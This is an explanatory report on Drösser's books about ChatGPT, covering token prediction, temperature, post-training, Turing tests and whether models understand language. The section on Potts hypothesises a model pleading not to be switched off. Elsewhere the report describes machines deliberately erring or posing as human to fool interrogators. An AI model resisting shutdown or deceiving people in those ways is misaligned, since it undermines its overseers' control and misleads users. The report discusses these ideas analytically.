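# Christoph Drösser's explanations of ChatGPT and large language models for German readers

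## Who Christoph Drösser is and what he has written about language models

Christoph Drösser is a German science journalist and author who lives in San Francisco. He worked for many years in the science section of the national weekly newspaper *Die Zeit*. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has been explaining to German readers how such programs produce text and whether they understand any of it. His main work on the subject is a short book, *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?* ("What is AI doing to our language?"), published in 2024 by Dudenverlag, which also publishes the Duden, the standard dictionary of German spelling.

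Drösser is a mathematician by training. According to Worldcrunch's author page, *Cristoph Drösser* [sic], he freelanced for print, television and radio for ten years after his studies in Bonn, then spent 18 years as an editor at Die Zeit. His profile at Weltreporter, a network of foreign correspondents, is titled *Wissenschaft, Technik und Kultur aus San Francisco* and has him at the paper from 1988 until 2015, or 27 years. The shorter period is more plausible because Hakai Magazine also gives 18 years, and a start in about 1996 leaves room for the ten years of freelancing, which included a 1993–94 fellowship for science journalists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

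Drösser has written the column "Stimmt's?" ("Is it true?") for Die Zeit since 1997. Uklitag's *Christoph Drösser* describes it as a column that answers readers' questions about everyday phenomena. Much of the work involves checking urban myths, scientific and otherwise. From 2004 to 2006 he was the first editor-in-chief of Zeit Wissen, a popular science magazine that grew out of the newspaper. He has also written more than 20 books, two of them for children. *Der Mathematikverführer* ("The Math Seducer") became a national bestseller in 2008, and the German mathematicians' society gave him its media prize that year. So he came to language models as a generalist who knew more mathematics than most journalists and had long experience checking common beliefs.

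In 2014 he spent seven weeks as journalist in residence at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. In his parting comments, on KITP's page *Christoph Drösser*, he admits that he sat in on lectures in a seminar where Edvard Moser presented his work on the sense of location in rats, and found the subject interesting but missed its importance. Moser won a Nobel Prize that year. Drösser also writes that the stay sped up a big decision he had been pondering for some time. He doesn't name the decision, but Columbia Journalism Review dates his move to San Francisco to the same year. He has freelanced from the city ever since, mainly for Die Zeit and German public radio, and says he lives there because he can watch the digital transformation up close, "for better or worse". In 2017 he held a second residency, at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. His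 directory entry, The Open Notebook's *Christoph Droesser*, now lists artificial intelligence among its keywords, along with mathematics and musicology.

### What reached the public on 30 November 2022

A large language model is a neural network, a program made up of many simple, connected calculating units. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A chatbot is a program that people can converse with, usually in writing. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that uses a large language model.

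A prompt is the text a user enters. It can be a question, an instruction or the first half of a sentence, and the model answers or continues it. Drösser introduces the word as the name of the input field. Hug, Missomelius and Ortner, in their *Editorial* to a volume on AI, use it for what people type into that field, which is the more common meaning and the one that fits phrases like "a good prompt".

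Language models existed before that November, but now the public could type a sentence in plain German and get a fluent answer on almost any topic. In *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?* (2024), Drösser remarks that most people first heard of the technology after that date. He illustrates the change with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung's well-known advertising slogan, "Dahinter steckt immer ein kluger Kopf" (there is always a clever mind behind it). He argues that readers could safely assume this of any text until recently, because people had written all of it, but that with ChatGPT they no longer can.

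According to *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a report by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, ChatGPT spread faster than any app before it, and Germany has more paying subscribers than any other country in Europe. The foundation also reports that users are younger than the population as a whole, tend to be better educated and are more often men, so many other people could still have needed an introduction. The 29th edition of the spelling dictionary, Duden (2024), came out on 20 August 2024 and included "Sprachmodell" (language model), "ChatGPT" and the verb "prompten" among its 3,000 new entries. Kathrin Kunkel-Razum, who heads the dictionary's editorial office, had edited Drösser's book a few months earlier.

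### The earlier book on talking machines

Drösser wrote about computers and language before ChatGPT existed. His 2020 book *Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden* ("When things talk to us") is a history of computational linguistics, the field that tries to enable machines to process human language. The fullest description of the book is Christian Erxleben's review for the German technology site BASIC thinking. The review has the same title as the book and follows it from beginning to end.

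The book is 146 pages long. Drösser starts in 1950 with the Turing test, the British mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written conversation passes for a human's. He then covers the first speaking machines, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, neural networks, and Google's BERT, a 2018 language model used mainly to analyse text. Between the theoretical passages, interviews with specialists show how people apply the theory. According to Erxleben, readers will understand how humans and machines each learn to speak, and what the machines fail at.

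The book's last pages are about the data people leave behind when they die. Drösser writes that our grandparents left few texts and pictures, whereas we will leave more digital data than any person could ever sort through. An AI could sort through it and learn to imitate a dead person's way of writing. Drösser ends the book by asking whether someone who talks to such an imitation is talking to a thing or to a human being.

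Erxleben recommends the book to beginners without reservation and praises Drösser for making complicated systems clear without being flippant. The review is short and friendly, and Erxleben doesn't test any of the explanations in it. Erxleben does note that Drösser was not an enthusiast and criticised both the ways machines can manipulate people and the hold Amazon and Google had on the voice assistant market.

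Two years later, the technology and the dominant company had changed much more than the questions had. The 2024 book again begins its story with people wondering whether a machine could ever talk.

### The Duden book, chapter by chapter

*Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?* has an introduction and five chapters. The first, "Der Traum von der sprechenden Maschine" ("The dream of the talking machine"), starts with the history of the idea. René Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine in human shape would always give itself away because it could not use words as people do. The chapter then moves on to Denis Diderot, Turing and ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. Drösser then plays Turing's game with ChatGPT, prints several pages of the exchange and invites readers to judge for themselves.

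Chapter 2, "Large Language Models – die Masse macht's" (roughly, "sheer quantity makes it work"), covers the technology. At ten pages, it is shorter than chapters 1 (14 pages), 3 (16) and 4 (22), and readers who want a detailed account of the technology will need another book.

Chapter 3 is a "Grundkurs in Prompt-Engineering", a basic course in wording prompts to get the best results from the model. Drösser wrote it for people who have only an ordinary chat window and assumes that they cannot adjust the model's technical settings. He covers only text, although most chatbots could by then also process pictures, and he does not use plug-ins, add-on programs that let ChatGPT do things such as search the internet. He himself used the paid version 4.0. The chapter also describes how he gave ChatGPT a mathematics test that he had helped develop for Die Zeit. He thinks the new profession of "prompt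 engineer" might last as a separate job, or employers might soon expect the basics of nearly everyone who works with language.

In the title of chapter 4, Drösser announces the end of the "Besinnungsaufsatz", the reflective essay in which German pupils state a problem, collect arguments on both sides and reach a verdict. At 22 pages, the chapter is longer than any before it. Drösser draws on his position between two countries to explain to German readers why ChatGPT alarmed American universities. These universities don't select students by grades alone. Applicants must also write a personal essay, and an industry of coaches charges high fees to help them. ChatGPT has made people doubt the usefulness of these essays, and Drösser doesn't think that is a bad thing.

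For the last chapter, Drösser adapted another slogan, this one from a well-known German advertisement for the soft drink Bluna: "Sind wir nicht alle ein bisschen ChatGPT?" ("Aren't we all a little bit ChatGPT?"). He refuses to equate how language models and people produce text, but he wants to argue that people sometimes behave like little ChatGPTs when they communicate.

### The model's words and the author's

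Drösser explains in the introduction that a book about ChatGPT has to include text by ChatGPT. The book prints everything the model wrote in a special typeface. Some of this text is replies to prompts that he typed in as demonstrations. The rest is summaries that open every chapter, where readers would expect to hear from the author.

Drösser did not edit any of these texts, but he admits to one intervention. When he wasn't yet happy with a version, he pressed "Erneut generieren" ("Regenerate"), which makes the model produce a new answer to the same prompt. The new answer nearly always differs from the old one because the system contains an element of chance.

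Drösser deserves credit for admitting this. ChatGPT wrote the summaries and nobody edited the wording, but he, a professional writer, chose them from an undisclosed number of attempts. They therefore show how ChatGPT writes when someone with taste selects the output. To judge how good its first attempt usually is, a reader would also need the rejected versions.

The summaries also make it easy to misquote Drösser. The one for chapter 5 states flatly that genuine innovation remains foreign to machines, but ChatGPT wrote that sentence. In his own introduction, Drösser warns against very similar claims, writing that one should not assert that language models will never have this or that ability with language. Readers who overlook the typeface and cite the summary as his opinion will attribute to him the kind of verdict he advises against.

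### What he set out to cover

Drösser limits the book to how the new technology affects the way people deal with language. He explicitly leaves out whether these systems should be regulated, how much oversight AI companies need, and what machine-produced texts, pictures and sounds mean for copyright. These were important issues in early 2024, when the European Union was completing its AI Act, but leaving them out allowed him to focus on things readers could try themselves.

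The advertising was less restrained. The blurb on BookBeat's page for *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache* calls the spread of AI writing tools unstoppable and promises that the truthfulness of texts and the scope for manipulation will come to the fore in journalism and politics. The table of contents lists no chapter on journalism or politics, though it does list one on schools and universities, which the blurb also mentions.

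For now, Drösser wants to look closely at the technology without condemning or cheering it. He considers it far too early for a final judgement and quotes the philosopher Sybille Krämer, who wrote in an essay on the chatbot that today's errors are tomorrow's advances. He opens the book by advising people to read it as fast as possible, since it could be out of date by tomorrow. The joke is close to the truth, because he names Google's Bard as one of the rival systems to which most of his remarks also apply, and Google dropped that name in February 2024, within days of the date on the book's print file.

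He keeps to this neutrality fairly well, though he leans towards optimism, most clearly when he writes about schools. He recalls Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful, and says the fear was unfounded. Printing and the word processor met with similar suspicion. He grants that the objections always had some merit, but says people always concluded in the end that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. He also gives an example from the internet's early years. In the late 1990s, his son had to find information about hedgehogs online and print it out for homework. The boy proudly presented a stack of paper and thought he was done, but Drösser reports that he eventually learned he also had to read the pages.

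Drösser returned to the subject, this time in English, in *What can LLMs tell us about human linguistics?* (8 August 2025). In it, he interviews Steven Piantadosi, a neuroscience professor at the University of California, Berkeley, about what large language models mean for the theory of language.

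## How he explains text prediction

Drösser begins his course on prompts with the simplest thing a user can do, which is to type half a sentence and see what comes back. He titles the exercise "Einfach drauflosreden" (roughly, "just start talking"). He explains that it works because ChatGPT's developers built it to complete sentences word by word.

The model takes all the text so far, picks a likely next word, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. Other writers explain it to the public in much the same way. Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, uses the heading "It's Just Adding One Word at a Time". Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers who aren't programmers, adds that the units are tokens, chunks of text from a fixed list of 50,000 to 200,000. Most are whole words, but 30 to 40 percent are parts of words.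 "Word by word" is therefore a slight simplification, and the difference can matter in German, which has long compound nouns. Barolo also explains that the process ends when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a maximum length.

### A walk into town

Drösser's first prompt is "Gestern ging ich in die Stadt und sah ein" ("Yesterday I went into town and saw a"). ChatGPT continued with an impressive "Straßenkunstwerk" (street artwork) and described a huge mural of the city's skyline at sunset, with people stopping to take photos. Given the same prompt again, it produced a "Straßenmusiker-Duo" (duo of street musicians), one playing the violin and the other the guitar.

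Drösser doesn't discuss how grammar limits the next word in this example. After "sah", the indefinite article is "einen" for a masculine noun, "eine" for a feminine one and "ein" for a neuter one. If "ein" is an article here, a neuter noun has to follow, and both "Kunstwerk" and "Duo" are neuter. The sentence could also have continued without a neuter noun, as in "sah ein, dass …" ("realised that …") or "sah ein paar Freunde" ("saw a few friends"), but ChatGPT produced neither.

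A German compound takes its gender from its last part. "Straßenkunst" (street art) is feminine and "Straßenmusiker" (street musician) is masculine, so the sentence would have been wrong if either word had ended there. The endings "-werk" and "-Duo" make the compounds neuter, as the grammar requires. If the model assembled them from several tokens, we can't tell from the printed text whether a neuter ending already influenced the first piece or the model started with something plausible and then added an ending that fitted.

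In his 2020 book, *Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden*, Drösser compared early language programs to an adult learning a foreign language through vocabulary and grammar rules. These programs took programmers a lot of manual work and gave poor results. He wrote that neural networks rely less on abstract rules and learn more like a child picking up its first language, though he stressed that the two are only similar.

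Street musicians appear in both continuations, though in the mural story they turn up near the end, playing in the background. Chance changed what the narrator noticed first, but the scene is much the same. Two attempts are too few to show how much the continuations would vary over twenty.

### Maria at the lake

The second, longer prompt describes Maria standing on the shore and looking dreamily at a lake as a tourist steamer sounds its horn near the landing stage. The text breaks off after "Plötzlich" ("Suddenly"). In ChatGPT's continuation, an old man with a grey beard gently touches Maria's shoulder. He tells her he was once the captain of this steamer and points to the ship, which is now tying up.

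Drösser concludes from the comparison that a more general prompt gives the bot more room to invent, while a detailed opening keeps it within the given frame. The continuation of the detailed prompt keeps Maria, the lake and the steamer, and the approaching ship has now arrived, but it also adds a retired captain that nothing in the prompt called for. The bot can stay within the frame because each new word depends on the whole text so far, including the prompt. Drösser's rule is plausible, since extra detail usually makes many continuations less likely. But he prints only one continuation of this prompt, so readers can't see whether a second would have been more like the first than the continuation about the mural was like the one about the duo.

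With this method, Drösser adds, the user has hardly any control over the style or length of the story.

### Chance and temperature

Drösser thinks chance makes the system even less transparent. In the course on prompts, he mentions "temperature" only as a setting that programmers can change through a technical interface and his readers can't. Temperature controls how much chance enters the text.

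At each step the network gives every token on its list a score. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to them. For a token i with score sᵢ and a temperature T, the formula is:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The probability is proportional to exp(score/T), and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) omits the temperature T, which is the same as setting it to 1.

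In an example invented for this report, only three words are possible, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Word with score 2 | Word with score 1 | Word with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(The first and last rows add up to 101 because of rounding.) Changing T never changes the ranking, only the size of the lead. At T = 1, a word one point ahead of the next is about 2.7 times as likely. At T = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at T = 2 only 1.6 times.

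If the program always took the most likely word, the same prompt would always give the same answer, and according to Barolo the text would be dull and repetitive. With too much chance, the text stops making sense, because each odd word is very unlikely but there are so many of them that the program soon picks one. Developers therefore choose a temperature in between, and often also exclude the least likely words.

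Real distributions can be much flatter than the one in the table. In Barolo's example, a model continuing the phrase "The study found that" might give "participants" a probability of 8 percent, "women" 6, "men" 5 and "students" 3, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. With probabilities like these, two runs will usually diverge within a few words, and each then builds on its own text. For example, a run that has produced "Straßenkunstwerk" may well go on to describe a mural.

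Barolo notes that some models released since Drösser's book came out, including GPT-5, no longer let even programmers change the temperature. Programmers can instead choose how much effort the model puts into a problem.

### Where the scores come from

The network learns to give useful scores from existing text. The training program hides the next token, the network assigns probabilities to the candidates, and the program compares them with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. In the invented example at T = 1, the penalty is 0.41 if the favourite is right and 2.41 if the outsider is. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

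No human has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them, so developers can use as much text as they can collect. Drösser titled his chapter on the technology "Die Masse macht's", and the quantities are huge. Companies seldom disclose exactly what they train on, but the American research institute AI2 published the full collection of text used to train its first OLMo models. It holds three trillion tokens, and Barolo reports that 85 percent of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Performance improves in a fairly regular way as developers add text, computing power and parameters.

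Gomes and Shyam point out, however, that these regularities are a much better guide to how well a model will predict new text than to how well it will do on tests of reasoning. Quantity therefore explains ChatGPT's fluent German better than it explains the programming skills that, as Drösser reports, surprised many of its developers.

### The zoologist's method

Drösser explains that surprise by comparing the developers to zoologists studying a new species. They programmed the system, but they can find out how it reacts only by trying things. Even for them, he writes, the prompt is the only tool for examining it.

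Some important discoveries came about this way. Early models often failed at multi-step problems because they jumped straight to an answer. Researchers found that the models did much better if the examples in the prompt spelled out the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. According to Barolo, nobody planned the first signs of tool use either. Researchers noticed that sufficiently large models could recognise when they needed outside data and write a request for it.

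Besides prompting a model, developers can read the probability of every candidate token before the program draws one, and they can look inside the network. Barolo cites work from 2019, well before ChatGPT, in which researchers found that certain attention heads track which verb belongs to which subject, even over long distances. Attention heads are the components that relate the words of a text to one another. Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co* reports on researchers who are trying to develop a general theory of why large models learn so well, using concepts from physics.

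The comparison is better than the claim it is meant to illustrate, because zoologists dissect animals as well as watch them. It also fits the attention heads, since no programmer decided which relationships they should track. Those roles developed during training, and researchers had to discover them afterwards.

### What prediction leaves open

"Word by word" describes how the network produces text, but not what it has to compute to find a good next word. For some texts, it must have to compute quite a lot.

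During the Turing game in chapter 1 of his book, Drösser asks ChatGPT to multiply 634 by 226, and it answers "143,284". The digits are correct. Few web pages can contain that particular product, so the model probably calculated it rather than repeating it from its training text. The comma seems to be carried over from English text, where it marks thousands, but a German reader would take it for a decimal point. Calling the answer a "likely continuation" explains little about either the arithmetic or the misplaced comma, because the phrase fits both equally well.

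Gomes and Shyam argue against the slogan that language models "can only predict next-tokens". In their view, prediction is how a model acquires language, and this implies no fundamental limit on what the model can then do with it. They add that refuting the slogan doesn't prove that models have any particular ability. PBS's *How Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Work* is less careful and tells its audience that, to guess the next word well, the AI "also has to understand the sentence". Guessing well does require suitable computation, but whether any of that computation deserves to be called understanding needs a separate argument.

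### Training after the text

The ChatGPT that Drösser used had already gone through post-training, which is further training to follow instructions and solve tasks. Without it, a model has learned only to continue text, so it extends an instruction instead of carrying it out. Barolo showed the difference by running two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral. The version without post-training continued the text of the instruction, while the other answered it.

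Drösser's half-sentence example doesn't show this difference, because the helpful response to an unfinished sentence is to continue it. A question would have been a clearer example, because a model without post-training might well have followed it with another question.

Post-training usually begins with examples of instructions and good answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 of them, written by people, for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers now often use millions, some of them machine-generated. At this stage the model is still trained to predict the next token, but the goal then changes. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second network that estimates how much people would like a given answer. They then adjust the language model to make answers with high estimates more likely. After that, a word's probability reflects the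 rankers' preferences as well as how common the word is in similar texts.

More recent models get another round of training, on tasks in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and the training rewards it when the answer is right. The steps help because the network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. By writing fifty tokens before the result, it can do far more computation than if it had to fit all the work into one or two, and it can build on each step because the step becomes part of the text it continues.

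The same loop lets models use tools. A model can't find today's weather in Vienna in its training text, but it can write a short request in a fixed format that names a weather service and the city. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the reply to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent repeats this many times, for instance by searching a database, examining the results and trying another tool. The plug-ins that Drösser left out of his exercises were an early form of this, and he was sure many more would exist by the time his book reached the shops.

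Current models still produce their text piece by piece, as Drösser describes. His later remark that a language model's only intention is to continue the user's prompt best fits a model without post-training. When developers have rewarded a model thousands of times for correct proofs or working programs, it continues the text as a means of producing them, and the reward depends on the finished result.

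## Whether language models understand what they say

People who ask whether ChatGPT understands anything may be asking whether it sounds human, thinks, wants to achieve something with its sentences, or knows what its words mean. Drösser discusses all four questions. Evidence that a program does one of these things isn't necessarily evidence that it does the others.

### The parrot and the psychotherapist

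Descartes named two signs that would reveal a machine. It could not use words as people do, and it would act only "according to the disposition of its organs". Drösser restates the second sign in modern terms as following the rigid instructions of a program, whereas reason helps people in any situation. Diderot was more generous, writing in 1769 that if someone found a parrot that could answer everything, he would call it a thinking being without hesitation.

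Drösser says this parrot now exists and is called ChatGPT. Its answers may be right or wrong, original or dull, but they always sound human. ChatGPT therefore thinks by Diderot's standard, though Drösser doesn't draw that conclusion. He writes that we know such programs are "seelenlose Algorithmen" (soulless algorithms) but still feel an uncanny closeness when they talk to us in well-formed sentences.

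His main explanation is that language gives us our best access to another person's inner life. We can't observe other people's thoughts and feelings directly, so we infer them from clues such as choice of words, accent or dialect. Psychologists and philosophers call this "theory of mind". Drösser had already written in *Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden* (2020) that we can't help searching a synthetic voice for signs of a personality. He called the talking devices "Entitäten" (entities) because he didn't want to say "Wesen" (beings).

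ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, often just turned the user's own statement around. In Drösser's example, a user mentions travelling by boat and the program replies, "Tell me about boats." Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote that the magic crumbles once someone explains the mechanism. Yet people told ELIZA their most intimate secrets and said they felt understood, even after they had learned how it worked. Feeling understood is therefore poor evidence that a program understands.

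### A game that ChatGPT keeps interrupting

Drösser asked ChatGPT to play a human being while he acted as the judge. It agreed but slipped up immediately. When he asked "How are you?", it replied that it had no feelings, then apologised for forgetting the game and said it was fine. It said it had eaten a croissant for breakfast, but that as a computer program it didn't eat. It also said it had been in love a few times "within our game" but couldn't fall in love in reality. When Drösser teased it for multiplying so fast for a human, it replied that it was having a good day for sums.

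According to Drösser, ChatGPT stresses in every answer that it is a program, and the dialogue is fairly fluent without those sentences. This is slightly overstated, because the last two replies he prints, about the user's marriage and child, contain no disclaimer. ChatGPT didn't have to talk about itself in those replies. It offered congratulations and asked the next question, much as ELIZA would have done, a likeness Drösser also points out.

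The interruptions probably come from post-training. A judge would look for them, so deleting them changes the result. Drösser also knew all along that ChatGPT was answering. His transcript is good evidence of fluency, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have fooled anyone.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that a machine built for the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave the right digits straight away.

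### Where the 30 percent comes from

Drösser describes the Turing test, "put simply", as a five-minute chat with one hidden partner. He writes that a program should count as intelligent if it fools people in at least 30 percent of cases.

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore compared with the man and doesn't have to reach a fixed percentage. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 40 percent of games, for instance, the machine would have to fool them in about 40 percent too.

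Drösser's 30 percent comes from a prediction later in the paper, where Turing sets out his own beliefs. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, and so at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular individuals, also distinguishes this prediction from the test's criterion. Turing did not say that a machine reaching this figure was intelligent. He considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed the game as a replacement.

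Drösser's 30 percent threshold for passing is low. *Who are you?* describes an experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players facing a language model identified it in only 60 percent of games. The models fooled people in the other 40 percent and would have passed, although the players still did better than guessing.

### The experiment of 2025

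A year after the book, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a stricter test, using the three-player form, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each interrogator wrote to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Random guessing would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

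The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA. They instructed all the models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information such as recent news. In some games, they also told two of the models to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world.

| Machine | Students chose it as the human | Prolific workers chose it | Both groups |
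|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the role | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the role | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the role, GPT-4.5 clearly beat the real people in both groups. Without it, both newer models would still have passed 30 percent overall, and even ELIZA came within three points of that mark among the Prolific workers. Drösser had given ChatGPT only a short instruction to act human, so his game was closer to the tests without the role.

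*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that the earlier successes had all been in English, with participants in the United States and an elaborate prompt. In its own experiment, the model also passed in Finnish, a language with far less training text. This makes the American result hard to attribute to English alone.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Drösser had asked mostly about human experiences, and such questions were among the least effective. Interrogators did better when they said something strange to see how the witness would react. A witness's not knowing something was one of the better reasons for deciding it was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human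 because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

### Text without a thought

The last chapter of Drösser's book opens with the philosopher Vilém Flusser's 1989 claim that anyone who writes must have thought first. Drösser says this no longer holds, because the new programs can produce masses of text without thinking. People must laboriously turn cloudy, unspoken ideas into a line of words. Drösser writes that language models don't have to do this work because they have no such ideas.

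Drösser asserts this more than he argues for it. He is right that fluent text is no longer reliable evidence of thought, but that doesn't show that thought is absent. A network does a lot of computation before producing each word, and newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Someone who takes "thought" to mean conscious thought can reasonably say that none of this counts, but then no transcript could settle the question.

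Turing had already answered a similar demand from Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would leave each of us sure only of our own mind, and that people normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness answers that it wouldn't scan, and then rejects "a winter's day", which would scan, because nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

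Drösser could have asked follow-up questions like these. His own questions, about breakfast and love, were about a personal life that ChatGPT could only make up, so they tested its ability to play a person more than its understanding.

### Can a program promise anything?

Drösser's fuller argument about intention starts from the speech act, the British philosopher John Austin's term for an utterance that does something. When a registrar declares a couple married, their legal status changes. If the wife shouts "I'm leaving you!" a year later, that is also an act and may have consequences. Someone who apologizes admits guilt and offers peace, but the apology takes full effect only if the other person accepts it.

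The argument then runs as follows:

1. People perform speech acts because they want to bring something about.
2. A language model has only one intention, which is to continue the user's prompt word by word.
3. Its sentences therefore aren't speech acts, even when they look like them.

For his conclusion, Drösser quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University. Dietterich writes that a model doesn't try to inform, persuade, warn or befriend anyone. It can't promise or negotiate, and it has no duty to answer truthfully. Drösser adds that ChatGPT can nevertheless produce sentences that express such intentions, which complicates the matter. When it writes that it is fine, he wonders whether being unwell would mean an overloaded server or a few blown fuses. The apology in the Turing game also had the right form, but it's unclear whether anyone was sorry.

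Post-training gives ChatGPT something like a goal, whether or not it feels any desire, so the second premise fits it poorly. The first premise is also doubtful, because some speech acts depend more on rules and official roles than on anyone's state of mind. The registrar's words take effect because the law gives them force, whatever the registrar wants. A machine could perform such acts on behalf of an institution, as a ticket machine does when it sells a ticket.

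Dietterich's remark about promising and truthfulness is more convincing. A promise creates an obligation, and someone has to be answerable if it is broken. With a chatbot, that could only be the company or person using it. Having its own goals wouldn't make a model answerable unless people could also hold it to its promises.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen reaches Dietterich's conclusion without relying on the claim about a single intention. Tiehen argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. A theory of mind is a causal theory, since it explains what people do by what they believe and want, so models can't have one, and nobody can perform speech acts without one. The argument depends mainly on the first step. A model that finds the cause of a fault in an unfamiliar program at least behaves as if it grasped some causal relations,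 and Tiehen needs a reason to discount that.

### Potts and the plea

Dietterich was replying to an essay by the linguist Christopher Potts. Drösser places Potts at the University of Massachusetts, but Luohan Academy's 2023 profile, *Chris Potts*, lists him as professor and chair of linguistics at Stanford. The profile dates the essay to 6 October 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Drösser dates neither the essay nor Dietterich's comment, and he writes that Potts concedes that "today's" models have no intentions and simply babble. Readers in 2024 would have taken this to mean ChatGPT, but Potts was writing about its predecessors.

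Potts didn't rule out that later systems would develop intentions. He predicted that by 2070 there would be a language model that begs its human minder to keep it running when someone threatens to switch it off, and that the plea would strike us as real rather than as a pre-programmed trick.

Begging is a weak test because novels and films are full of machines that plead for their lives, and a model trained on such stories can continue one. Potts adds that the plea must seem genuine, but this depends on the listener, and ELIZA seemed genuine enough to its users even though it followed only a few rules. If a model worked to stay switched on in many different situations, including ones that didn't resemble a story, and gave up other rewards to do so, that would be good evidence that it had a goal. It still wouldn't show that the model was afraid, and a model that never pleaded might also have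 goals.

For Drösser, the essay's real subject is whether language models know what their words mean. He prefers not to speculate about the next 50 years.

### Words and the things they stand for

Sceptics argue that models have syntax but no semantics, meaning that they can arrange words correctly without knowing what the words mean. Drösser explains this by comparing a model with a baby. The model processes huge amounts of text and learns to combine words quite skilfully, but without any connection to reality. The baby learns from fairly few examples but ties each utterance to an object or event in the world. Specialists call this tie grounding. On this view, AI models will never be our equals because they lack it.

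Drösser writes that Potts "hatte es auf das Argument abgesehen", meaning that Potts was attacking the argument, though a hasty reader could take it for his own. According to Luohan Academy, Potts wrote in the essay that we have no reason to think language models can't achieve understanding. Drösser puts the argument's conclusion in the subjunctive, which German uses to report what others say, so he isn't committing himself to it. The conclusion would also be hard to reconcile with his own warning against saying "never".

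By 2023 Potts had become more confident. He saw a lot of evidence that models were mapping words to concepts that humans would recognise, and thought this put them "on the road to true understanding". He told Luohan Academy that children and models may learn in different ways, but "nobody has shown me that the end state couldn't be the same". He added that understanding wouldn't make models trustworthy, since people understand language and aren't always trustworthy either.

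Potts is right about that step, because learning from few examples is evidence that children learn efficiently, but it is little evidence of what a slower learner eventually understands. The models' lack of connection to the world is a more serious objection, though it was already somewhat weaker when the book came out. Users could upload pictures, and a model that fetches today's weather connects the word "rain" to a measurement. These connections are limited compared with those of a child who has felt rain. A model may well know a great deal about how "rain" relates to "umbrella" and "harvest" but understand little or nothing of what the word means to someone standing in the rain.

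Understanding seems to be a matter of degree. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that large language models "appear to possess some understanding of language", which seems about right. Asking the models whether they understand won't help much. Quanta Magazine's interview with Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025), introduces them as black boxes that choose words but can't communicate their reasons.

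### People as little ChatGPTs

Drösser writes that people sometimes communicate like "kleine ChatGPTs" (little ChatGPTs). He is suggesting that people, like the models, can perhaps produce words without any thought behind them. The comparison doesn't credit the models with any more understanding.

People also follow patterns when they use language. Most people answer "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" without first considering how they feel. Drösser's chapter on schools gives longer examples. He says ChatGPT is especially good at the reflective essay because the form is so schematic, and pupils were following it long before the chatbot arrived. American college applicants follow patterns too. Coaches supposedly tell Black and Latino students to describe how they overcame disadvantage, and often advise students of Asian descent to play down their background.

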